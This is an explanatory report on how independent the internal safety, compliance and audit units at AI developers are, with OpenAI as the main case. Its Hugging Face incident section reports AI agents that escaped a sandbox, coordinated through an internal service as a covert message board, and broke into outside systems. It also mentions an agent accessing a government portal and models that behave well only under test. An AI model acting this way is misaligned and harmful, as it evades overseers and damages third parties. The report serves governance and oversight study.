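# Independence of Internal Safety and Compliance Units in AI Developers

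## What makes an internal safety or compliance unit independent?

Internal safety and compliance units are groups of employees who check their own company's work. At an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, a safety unit assesses and reduces the dangers of the company's models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. A compliance unit checks that the company follows the law and its own published rules. At several large developers, those rules include a safety framework, which sets out what safeguards a model needs given its abilities, and who decides.

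Safety and compliance staff sometimes have to report findings that their managers would rather not hear. A finding that a model needs stronger safeguards can delay a release for months while competitors keep selling. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2023) notes that several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short, but argues that a pause would cost them so much that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. Whether anyone inside the company can resist those incentives depends largely on independence, meaning the ability to reach, report and act on a finding without the consent of the people it concerns.

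### Four kinds of unit

Safety research and evaluation teams do the technical work. Researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. Evaluators test what a model can do, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or give an amateur useful help with a biological weapon, and then try to bypass its safeguards.

A release advisory group reads the evaluators' results and recommends that the company release the model, hold it back or add protections. Someone else, usually a senior executive, makes the decision.

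Lawyers check a planned release against statutes, contracts and the safety framework, while security staff control who can access the files that make up a trained model. Both groups often handle complaints from colleagues as well. At OpenAI, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations and may pass some of them to the board's audit committee.

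Internal audit tests whether the company's controls work. It reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. Schuett notes that the term causes confusion because people also use it for any check a company carries out on itself. An evaluation team that tests its employer's model performs an internal audit only in that looser sense.

### One release decision and the three lines model

Many companies, especially banks, divide these duties according to the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line takes the risk, the second line oversees it, and the third line, internal audit, checks both. All three lines work at the same time, and one team can fill more than one of these roles.

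Suppose that Larkfield, an invented developer, has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it next month. The model can help an amateur with a biological weapon. Larkfield's safety framework allows the sale only if testers defeat the model's safeguards in no more than 5 of 100 attempts.

The research lead and the product manager belong to the first line. They built the model, will get the credit if it sells, and remain responsible for managing its dangers. The evaluators and the release advisory group do second-line work. They make the 100 attempts, question the engineers' account of the safeguards and recommend a decision. The lawyers are usually second line too. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which applies the three lines model to AI companies, classes a legal team as second line while it only advises, and as first line once it makes the decisions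 and is itself responsible for compliance.

Internal audit checks whether the review itself can be trusted. Its staff ask whether the evaluators tested the version that Larkfield will sell, whether someone fixed the pass mark before the results came in, and whether the advisory group saw the full record or only a page of highlights. The head of audit takes the answers to the board, because outside directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. In the arrangement Schuett describes, the chief risk officer reports to the board on the size of the risk, and the head of audit advises it on how far to trust that report.

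Real teams do not fit this scheme neatly. Engineers who build a safety filter are doing first-line work even if their job titles include the word "safety", and if they then evaluate the filter, they are reviewing their own work. Schuett advises companies to avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, because those teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. Following that advice could mean that the reviewers understand the models less well.

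The IIA replaced its earlier paper on the Three Lines Model in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* (2026), but kept the core structure. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk management commentator Norman Marks complains that the second line now covers anyone who supplies expertise, support, monitoring or challenge, which could include much of a finance department. On that reading, a safety researcher at an AI developer who helps a colleague improve a safeguard would count as second line, even without checking anyone's work.

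The model is widely used, but its effectiveness is not well established. In the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a survey of over 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025, 72% said that their organisation used it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. He did find some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. In that survey, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the results reflect perceptions.

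In the earlier paper, the IIA wrote that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A reporting line is the chain of managers through which a unit receives its orders, budget and appraisals and passes on its findings. Evaluators and release advisers at AI developers do mostly second-line work, so the useful question is how independent they are and where that independence fails.

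### Six questions that test independence

A unit's independence depends partly on who appoints and dismisses its head. For internal audit, the IIA gives both powers to the board. The power to dismiss probably matters more from day to day, because a head of evaluation who knows that the chief executive can remove her will weigh each finding against the risk of losing her job, even if the chief executive never mentions it.

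A unit's independence depends partly on who sets its pay and budget. A manager who cannot fire an evaluator may still decide her bonus or understaff her team. At an AI developer, the budget includes computing time, without which nobody can test a large model. Evaluators also need enough time to do their work, and Schuett warns that the rush to release models could pressure auditors to hurry. The IIA therefore wants the board to approve the audit plan and the resources for it.

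A unit's independence also depends on what it can see. The IIA says internal auditors should have "unfettered access" to people, resources and data. Schuett reports the criticism that second-line reviewers may not recognise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Developers have reasons to limit access, since the details of a model's design would be valuable to competitors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Ferentinos and colleagues, 2025) lists tiered and time-limited access among the ways to let auditors in despite this risk. A practical check is whether reviewers can retrieve a record themselves or have to ask its owner for it.

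A unit also needs a way to report findings without going through the manager it criticises, who can soften them before passing them on. The IIA wants heads of audit to meet the board with no managers present, and it accepts direct lines to the board for chief risk and compliance officers. Rules for reporting to people outside the company are harder to settle. In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal, in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, which the three dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the dismissals left everyone at the company "guessing where the line is".

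A unit may have the power to advise on a release, delay it, or veto it. Internal audit has no veto by design. The IIA keeps auditors out of management decisions because an auditor who blocked a release would later have to judge her own decision. She can instead take her findings to the board, which can stop the release. A release advisory group that can neither delay a launch nor reach the board must rely on persuasion.

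Last, a unit's independence depends on whether its members stand to gain from the decision. Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares. If an evaluator holds shares worth $1 million and a delayed launch would cut the company's value by 5%, a finding that delays the launch would cost her $50,000. This gives her a reason to avoid such a finding even if nobody threatens her. Careers create the same conflict more slowly, for instance if the research lead whose model she is testing decides whether she gets her next post.

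Good answers to some of these questions do not make up for bad answers to others. For example, protection from dismissal does little to make a head of evaluation independent if they see only the results that the research division selects.

### A unit that is independent on paper

A safety or compliance unit is captured when it serves the people it is meant to check. This can happen without bribes or orders, and the unit's reviewers may sincerely believe every report they sign. Schuett warns that even where internal audit is formally separate from senior management, executives often find informal ways to influence it. Reviewers who work beside people under pressure to sell may also come to share their appetite for risk. Schuett, citing earlier critics of the model, describes this as a weakness of the second line.

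Larkfield's Release Assurance Office, as invented as the company, shows how this can happen under a respectable charter.

| Question | Under the charter | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | The board does both. | The chief executive proposes a single candidate. The last two heads resigned at his request. |
| Who sets pay and budget? | The office has its own budget. | The research division lends it computing time and takes it back before a launch. |
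| What can it see? | It may see all safety results. | Researchers decide which results count as safety results and send a summary two days before each meeting. |
| Whom can it tell? | The head may address the board. | The company's chief lawyer edits her papers. She has never met the directors alone. |
| Can it stop anything? | The head may delay a release by 30 days. | The chief executive may waive the delay. No head has ever ordered one. |
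| Do its members gain? | They receive no launch bonus. | Half their pay comes in shares, and research managers decide their promotions. |

When the new model comes up for review, the testers defeat its safeguards in 8 of 100 attempts, above the limit of 5. The research lead objects that in three of the eight, the testers used knowledge that no amateur would have, and he may be right. The head of the office accepts the point, which lowers the count to 5. She then signs, and the directors receive one line recording her approval.

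Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and an honest correction would have left the same file behind. To tell whether the change was an honest correction, an auditor would have to look at many releases and check whether the office ever reclassifies a result in a way that delays a launch. It would also help to know whether, before testing began, anyone had written down what an amateur knows. The office's unused power to delay a launch is also ambiguous. Managers may fix problems early because they fear a delay, which would be a success, but this is the less likely explanation at a company that has already parted with two heads of the office.

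### Competence and authority are separate matters

Independence is separate from expertise and from authority, the power to make other people comply. An independent unit can still be wrong. A panel of retired judges with fixed terms and no shares could question Larkfield freely and still not notice that a test was too easy. Larkfield's own evaluators might notice within an hour, but they depend on the research division for computing time and promotion. The chief executive's deputy may be able to halt a release with one email, but the chief executive can dismiss him at any time. A professor who tests the model from outside may be both independent and expert, but can only publish the results.

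The distinction between competence, independence and authority matters when something goes wrong. If the evaluators missed a danger, the company needs better evaluators or better tests, and changing whom they report to will not provide either. If they found the danger but toned it down in their report, they lacked independence. If they reported it plainly and an executive released the model anyway, they lacked authority. Competence may be the hardest of the three to obtain, since, according to Schuett, few candidates know both AI and internal audit.

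### Closeness and distance

Evaluators who sit with the researchers hear about strange results over lunch, know which tests are weak, and can tell when a summary leaves something out. But they also become friends with the researchers and can't do their work without the researchers' goodwill. Moving the evaluators elsewhere weakens those relationships, but they also lose access to much of this information. Outside auditors are even more removed. Schuett observes that they may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that they typically see the company at only one point in time.

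The audit profession holds that independence need not mean isolation, and the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) repeats this for company boards. The roles already overlap. In the IIA's survey of late 2025, 32% of respondents said that their head of audit also had second-line duties, yet 80% saw no shared duty that put audit's independence at risk. The 80% figure is only limited reassurance, because the respondents were audit and risk staff judging their own arrangements, and reviewers who have lost their independence may be slow to notice. Independence also had a drawback, though a smaller one than might be expected. In the same survey, 24% said that audit's independence, or the perception of it, had limited communication between departments, while about half saw no significant effect on efficiency.

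AI developers have begun to try a middle position, in which outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside the company with access to its internal systems. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* the terms on which Apollo Research would place six such assessors at OpenAI for four months. They get access to unreleased models, training data and the company's researchers. In return, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

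## Who does this work at AI developers, and whom do they answer to?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides a release decision among three parties. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the result.

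OpenAI sets out this arrangement in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company plans to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

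### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The process begins with tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two levels of ability in each area. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by helping a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

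Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the advisory group. The group may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against them, and the evidence that they work. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the danger, so the group has to consider disruption to the business before the executives do.

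OpenAI's executives make the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining danger. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and control the resources for the work. A member who opposes a popular launch could therefore lose the seat within a year.

The advisory group does make the final decision on some narrower matters. It decides whether the framework covers a model when the answer is unclear, and it approves the descriptions of possible harm that the tests are based on. It also settles disagreements among staff about whether to publish a safety incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards. The power over disclosure may be the most useful, because it covers incidents that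 executives might prefer to keep quiet.

OpenAI did not name the group's members when it introduced the current rules in April 2025, as the newsletter Obsolete noted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. Without a list of members, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who build or sell a model also advise on its release.

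OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although the company can withhold highly sensitive details. A fair number of people could therefore, in principle, notice if the executives released a model against the group's advice. Any employee may also report a suspected breach of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

### What the board can see and stop

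The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the executives, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's framework does not give the head of the advisory group a right to meet the committee alone, so the directors may learn of a disagreement only from the executives who overruled the group. The directors could question the group's members, but they would first have to know there was something to ask about. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their open letter to the board, the committee and the advisory group after they had left the company.

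The committee was much less independent when OpenAI created it in May 2024. Its members included Altman and several employees whose work it was supposed to examine, such as the heads of security and preparedness. Altman had left by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured further commitments before they let OpenAI restructure its for-profit business. The committee stayed with the nonprofit and gained explicit authority to require safeguards, including halting a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend that board's meetings. The committee's authority is the strongest formal check in OpenAI's system because it does not require the chief executive's consent,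 but it works only if the committee learns of a problem in time. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, joined the committee, which should make it harder for executives to reassure its members with a weak technical argument.

OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the European Union, has its own board, which oversees the risks for the purposes of EU rules. Another subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI does not describe any separate staff to investigate for the Irish directors, so they may depend on the same reports as everyone else.

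OpenAI's lawyers have a large part in this system. The company promises continuing legal and compliance reviews to check that the people who manage risk follow the governance framework. Its legal department also decides which changes the framework needs and oversees them. The chief compliance officer, the head of security, the advisory group and several other officials may propose changes. The company presents important changes to the committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", but it does not say that either body must approve them.

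Both frameworks provide for audits of information security, but neither provides for an internal audit of safety. A security audit can establish who has access to a model, but not whether the advisory group received an honest account of the model's dangers. OpenAI has also let assessors from four outside organisations work inside the company, although Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they cannot read its internal messages.

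### Rules that OpenAI is rewriting

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by late November.

OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In early August, a new model, Astra, did well enough in tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first to do so. The company had to assess Astra while it was still revising the framework.

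The existing framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company instead paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the requirement to halt did not yet apply because its finding was still preliminary. But it says in the governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The executives who wanted to finish Astra also had the final say on whether the requirement applied.

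On 18 November, OpenAI described a broader system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Researchers now train and test a model in isolation first, then employees use it for ordinary work, and finally customers get access. The model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. This corrects a weakness in the older rules, which focus on release and require safeguards during development mainly for the most dangerous models.

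The advisory group's role is less clear under the new system. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the 2025 framework requires the group to review every release it covers. OpenAI may have loosened the wording only because there are more decisions to make, and a small group could hardly examine every research run. The looser wording might also let managers choose which decisions the group sees. OpenAI would need to specify in the rewritten framework which decisions must go to the group.

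### Reorganisations of the safety teams

The advisory group depends on reports from OpenAI's safety teams, and those teams have changed shape and leadership repeatedly since 2024.

The Superalignment team was the first to be dissolved. OpenAI announced it in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Obsolete, citing Fortune, reported that the team never received what it had been promised. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

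Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024, and the company divided his team among other departments. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as the successor to the Superalignment team, after 16 months. The company made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, but he had left by August.

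The Preparedness team, which assessed the most catastrophic dangers, survived longer but kept losing its leaders. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025, by his own account voluntarily, to work on healthcare applications. The company said at the time that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and brought all safety governance under the advisory group. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, and he held the job for about five months.

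None of the three seems to have led Preparedness for a full year. That does not show that anyone forced them out over unwelcome findings, and people change jobs often in this industry. But a new head needs time to learn which tests are weak and which assurances from researchers to distrust. Frequent changes also make it easier for executives to put off an objection until the person who raised it has left.

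In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work would figure earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Because Glaese is also responsible for research, she has to settle conflicts between research and safety that might otherwise have reached someone above her.

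The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that The Next Web added to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

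Despite the denial, both sides describe separate senior staff for separate dangers, and Scandinaro has moved to work on the consequences of AI that improves itself. They disagree on whether this still amounts to a team. In practice, it matters more whether anyone below Jain is responsible for assessing the dangers together, because a model's cybersecurity skills and its ability to act alone may each be only somewhat worrying but dangerous in combination. In May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework still listed a Head of Preparedness among the officials who could propose changes to it, but the August statement mentioned no such post.

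### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, a developer founded by former OpenAI employees, has given more formal authority to a single official. Under the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that created a material risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

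Anthropic's employees could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. The policy also provided a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to a member of the board.

Before a release, the officer and the chief executive had to share their decision and the underlying reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Releases did not need either body's approval, so the trust's influence came mostly from its power over who sat on the board.

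Anthropic's officer had more authority than OpenAI's advisory group, but not obviously more independence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is hard to intimidate and can get the chief executive's attention whenever he wants, but he is also likely to own a large stake in the company and to care about the success of the models he has to judge.

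Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that suitable corporate bodies would review and approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. It gave three councils as examples, two within the laboratory and one at Google, but did not say which would decide in a given case or who could overrule them.

The table sets out the main bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Not disclosed" means that the companies' frameworks do not settle the matter.

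| Unit | Head | Superior | Who may overrule it | Route to the board | Internal audit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety teams | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | The chief executive or a designate, on releases | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: preparedness work | A lead for each danger | Saachi Jain | The chief executive or a designate, on releases | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
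| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal in April 2025 | The executives, who appoint it | The chief executive or a designate | The committee can require reports from the executives | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, named in 2024 | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Not disclosed | It belongs to the board | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Jared Kaplan, named in 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The officer had to report serious breaches | Not disclosed, but outsiders reviewed compliance about once a year |

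### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's arrangements failed seriously in July 2026. The company was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Many copies of it were working as agents, pursuing tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found that they could write files to an internal service that stored software components, and they used it as a message board. The service also gave them a path to the internet. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated independently. It reported in *Brief independent investigation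 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's first warning seems to have been a storage service outage. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the company began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, 日本時事新聞 reports. The attack on Hugging Face still went ahead, on 11–13 July according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

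OpenAI had a monitoring system, but it was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. By this account, the failure was mainly one of competence, because a braver safety team with the same estimate would have made the same mistake.

The explanation leaves open who made the estimate and whether anyone on the safety teams challenged it. Monitoring also costs money. The stricter system OpenAI introduced afterwards adds about 20% to the computing power a model needs, and the company now requires it for training models at or above a set level of ability. If earlier monitoring also took computing power from research, managers had a reason to accept a low estimate of the model's abilities. An internal audit team could have asked whether the people who decided against monitoring would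 have had to pay for it.

The advisory group may never have had a reason to examine the model. Under the 2025 framework, the group mainly reviews models before release, although the framework also covers some powerful systems that only employees use. OpenAI can choose to apply the framework earlier if its staff forecast that a model could pose a severe danger during development, but that kind of forecast proved wrong in July. Giving the group a veto over releases would not have helped, because nobody was proposing to release the model.

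When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that its checks had also missed earlier incidents. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The company identified the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the company should have acted much faster. The search covered 50 petabytes of data, which explains why finding the breach took time but not why OpenAI then waited to tell the government.

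On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began to introduce an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Under this process, any employee may propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements.

On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send a question to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

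Detection was far better than in July, but stopping the run was slow. OpenAI has since described a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitoring that stops the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. The automatic stop matters more for independence because the central control depends on someone being willing to use it, and a junior employee might hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run at night.

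Internal checks worked better with Astra, which was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's evaluators found its dangerous abilities before release, and the company restricted work on it. OpenAI also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and held back its largest planned run, although it said the changes were not solely a response to the July breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Glaese said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

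Her statement suggests that an executive in charge of both research and safety can impose a substantial burden on researchers. It is weaker evidence that the staff below her can do the same. The pauses came after a public failure, when the company's leaders had their own reasons to be cautious, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra. If the evaluators demanded the pause and the executives gave way, the safety teams have considerable influence, but if the executives chose it themselves, that influence remains untested.

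## Should safety staff sit inside research, apart from it, or under the board?

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who also oversees research. A developer could instead give safety staff their own managers, separate from research up to the chief executive, or have some of them report directly to the board. Each design guards against a different failure, so the best choice depends partly on which failure the company is most likely to suffer.

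### The case for working inside research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger partly by telling staff in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often. As a result, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

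Researchers choose the training data, the behaviour they reward and the monitoring long before a model is finished. A safety specialist who attends the meetings where they make these choices may be able to change a plan with one comment. If the safety team first sees the model when it is nearly finished, it has little time to ask for changes, and the easy ones are no longer possible, so it has to ask the company to repeat expensive work.

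The attack on Hugging Face gives Chen's argument some support, because a safety unit that reviewed only release candidates would never have examined the research model behind most of the attack. Staff who worked beside the researchers would have had a better chance to ask why nobody was monitoring that model.

The Next Web, though mostly critical of OpenAI's changes, offered another argument for integration. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. If the person who assesses a model's hacking skills sits with the engineers who build it, they can start on a fix the same day. The Next Web adds that many security departments have moved staff into engineering teams for this reason.

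Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. The newsletter aidatumpoint noted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Mia Glaese, the head of research and safety, reports to Chen. An objection from OpenAI's safety staff therefore goes to Glaese and then to Chen, who are both also responsible for research, and it may never reach anyone else.

### The case for separate managers

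The head of a separate safety unit does not have to ask the research lead before refusing to approve a model. If the research lead disagrees, the two must take the dispute to someone above them both. This is slower and less pleasant than a conversation within one team, but it ensures that someone who can overrule research learns of the disagreement.

Separation can also improve the tests. Schuett observes that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and that their wish to release it quickly may lead them to play down worrying results, consciously or not. He notes that a separate team may test a model before release with prompts its developers have never seen. Engineers who know the prompts could, even unintentionally, train a model to handle them well while it remains dangerous in other situations.

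A separate team also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible. The Next Web argued that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to the Preparedness team as the one that decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, but has named only the executive to whom the leaders of this work report.

A safety unit separate from research relies on researchers to tell it what they are building. Its head usually answers to the chief executive, who may want to launch a model as much as the research lead does. The unit also needs leaders who stay long enough to use their powers. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

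### The case for auditors under the board

Schuett's argument for internal audit starts with directors' reliance on what executives tell them. He gives the example of OpenAI's directors, who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Some of them had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether an internal audit team would have changed anything, but the episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows.

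Auditors could help by questioning the evidence behind a safety claim. Schuett lists several ways evaluations can mislead, apart from the bias of the people who run them. A company may never have tested for a particular ability, laboratory results may be a poor guide to what a model does for real users, and a capable model might behave well only during tests. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, attend meetings where staff interpret the results, and check whether early results predict later ones.

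Internal auditors could also check whether managers follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer for raising a danger, the engineer could take the concern to the auditors, who could tell the board without sending sensitive details outside the company.

Internal auditors can't replace the staff who shape a model during training or decide on its release, but they can tell the directors if those staff are failing. In 2024, Schuett thought, based on public information, that no leading developer had an internal audit team.

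The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now gives developers a further reason to consider a unit that reports to the board. Companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the gravest risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the companies may choose who does this work.

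### How to build an internal audit team

Gomez and colleagues divide the design of an audit team into four choices: what it examines, who works on it, how often it audits and what it may see.

Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether its filters block harmful answers. This examines the source of the danger directly, but the findings go out of date quickly because attackers keep inventing new tricks. The work also needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Even an excellent result does not protect against a thief who copies the model.

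Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills for this, and the findings last longer. Such an audit can show whether staff would notice an attack on the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. It would probably have been the most useful kind at OpenAI before July 2026, because an auditor could have checked whether monitoring covered every capable model.

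Auditing the company's decisions is cheaper still. The auditors read documents and interview people to learn who may approve a release, what information they receive and who can override them. But a company can have good procedures on paper and poor technical controls. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unrepaired, which attackers exploited. Auditing all three areas gives the most dependable picture but costs the most.

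Auditors employed by the company know its systems, can check later whether managers fixed a fault, and can work without sharing confidential information outside it. But outsiders may suspect that the company is not judging itself impartially. Auditors recruited from the safety teams may also end up auditing controls they designed, unless the company imposes a waiting period.

An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies, but it knows less about the developer's technology and may hope to sell the developer other services. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, moved to a mixed one, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

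Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team led by a chief audit executive. This executive is an employee who writes the audit plan, reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. They rate the risks of each arrangement as follows.

| Team | Risk to independence | Risk of too little expertise | Risk to secrets | Risk of high cost or inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
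| Employees only | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Mixed | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outside firm | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

The main advantage of the mixed team is that the chief audit executive can decide how much each specialist sees. She can keep the most sensitive files among her own staff and answer the specialists' questions about them. Similarly, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

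The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the rating of low risk to independence looks generous. The chief audit executive would choose the specialists and control much of what they see. If the company's managers captured her, they would weaken the outside check as well. The directors could reduce this danger by choosing the specialists themselves or hearing from them in private.

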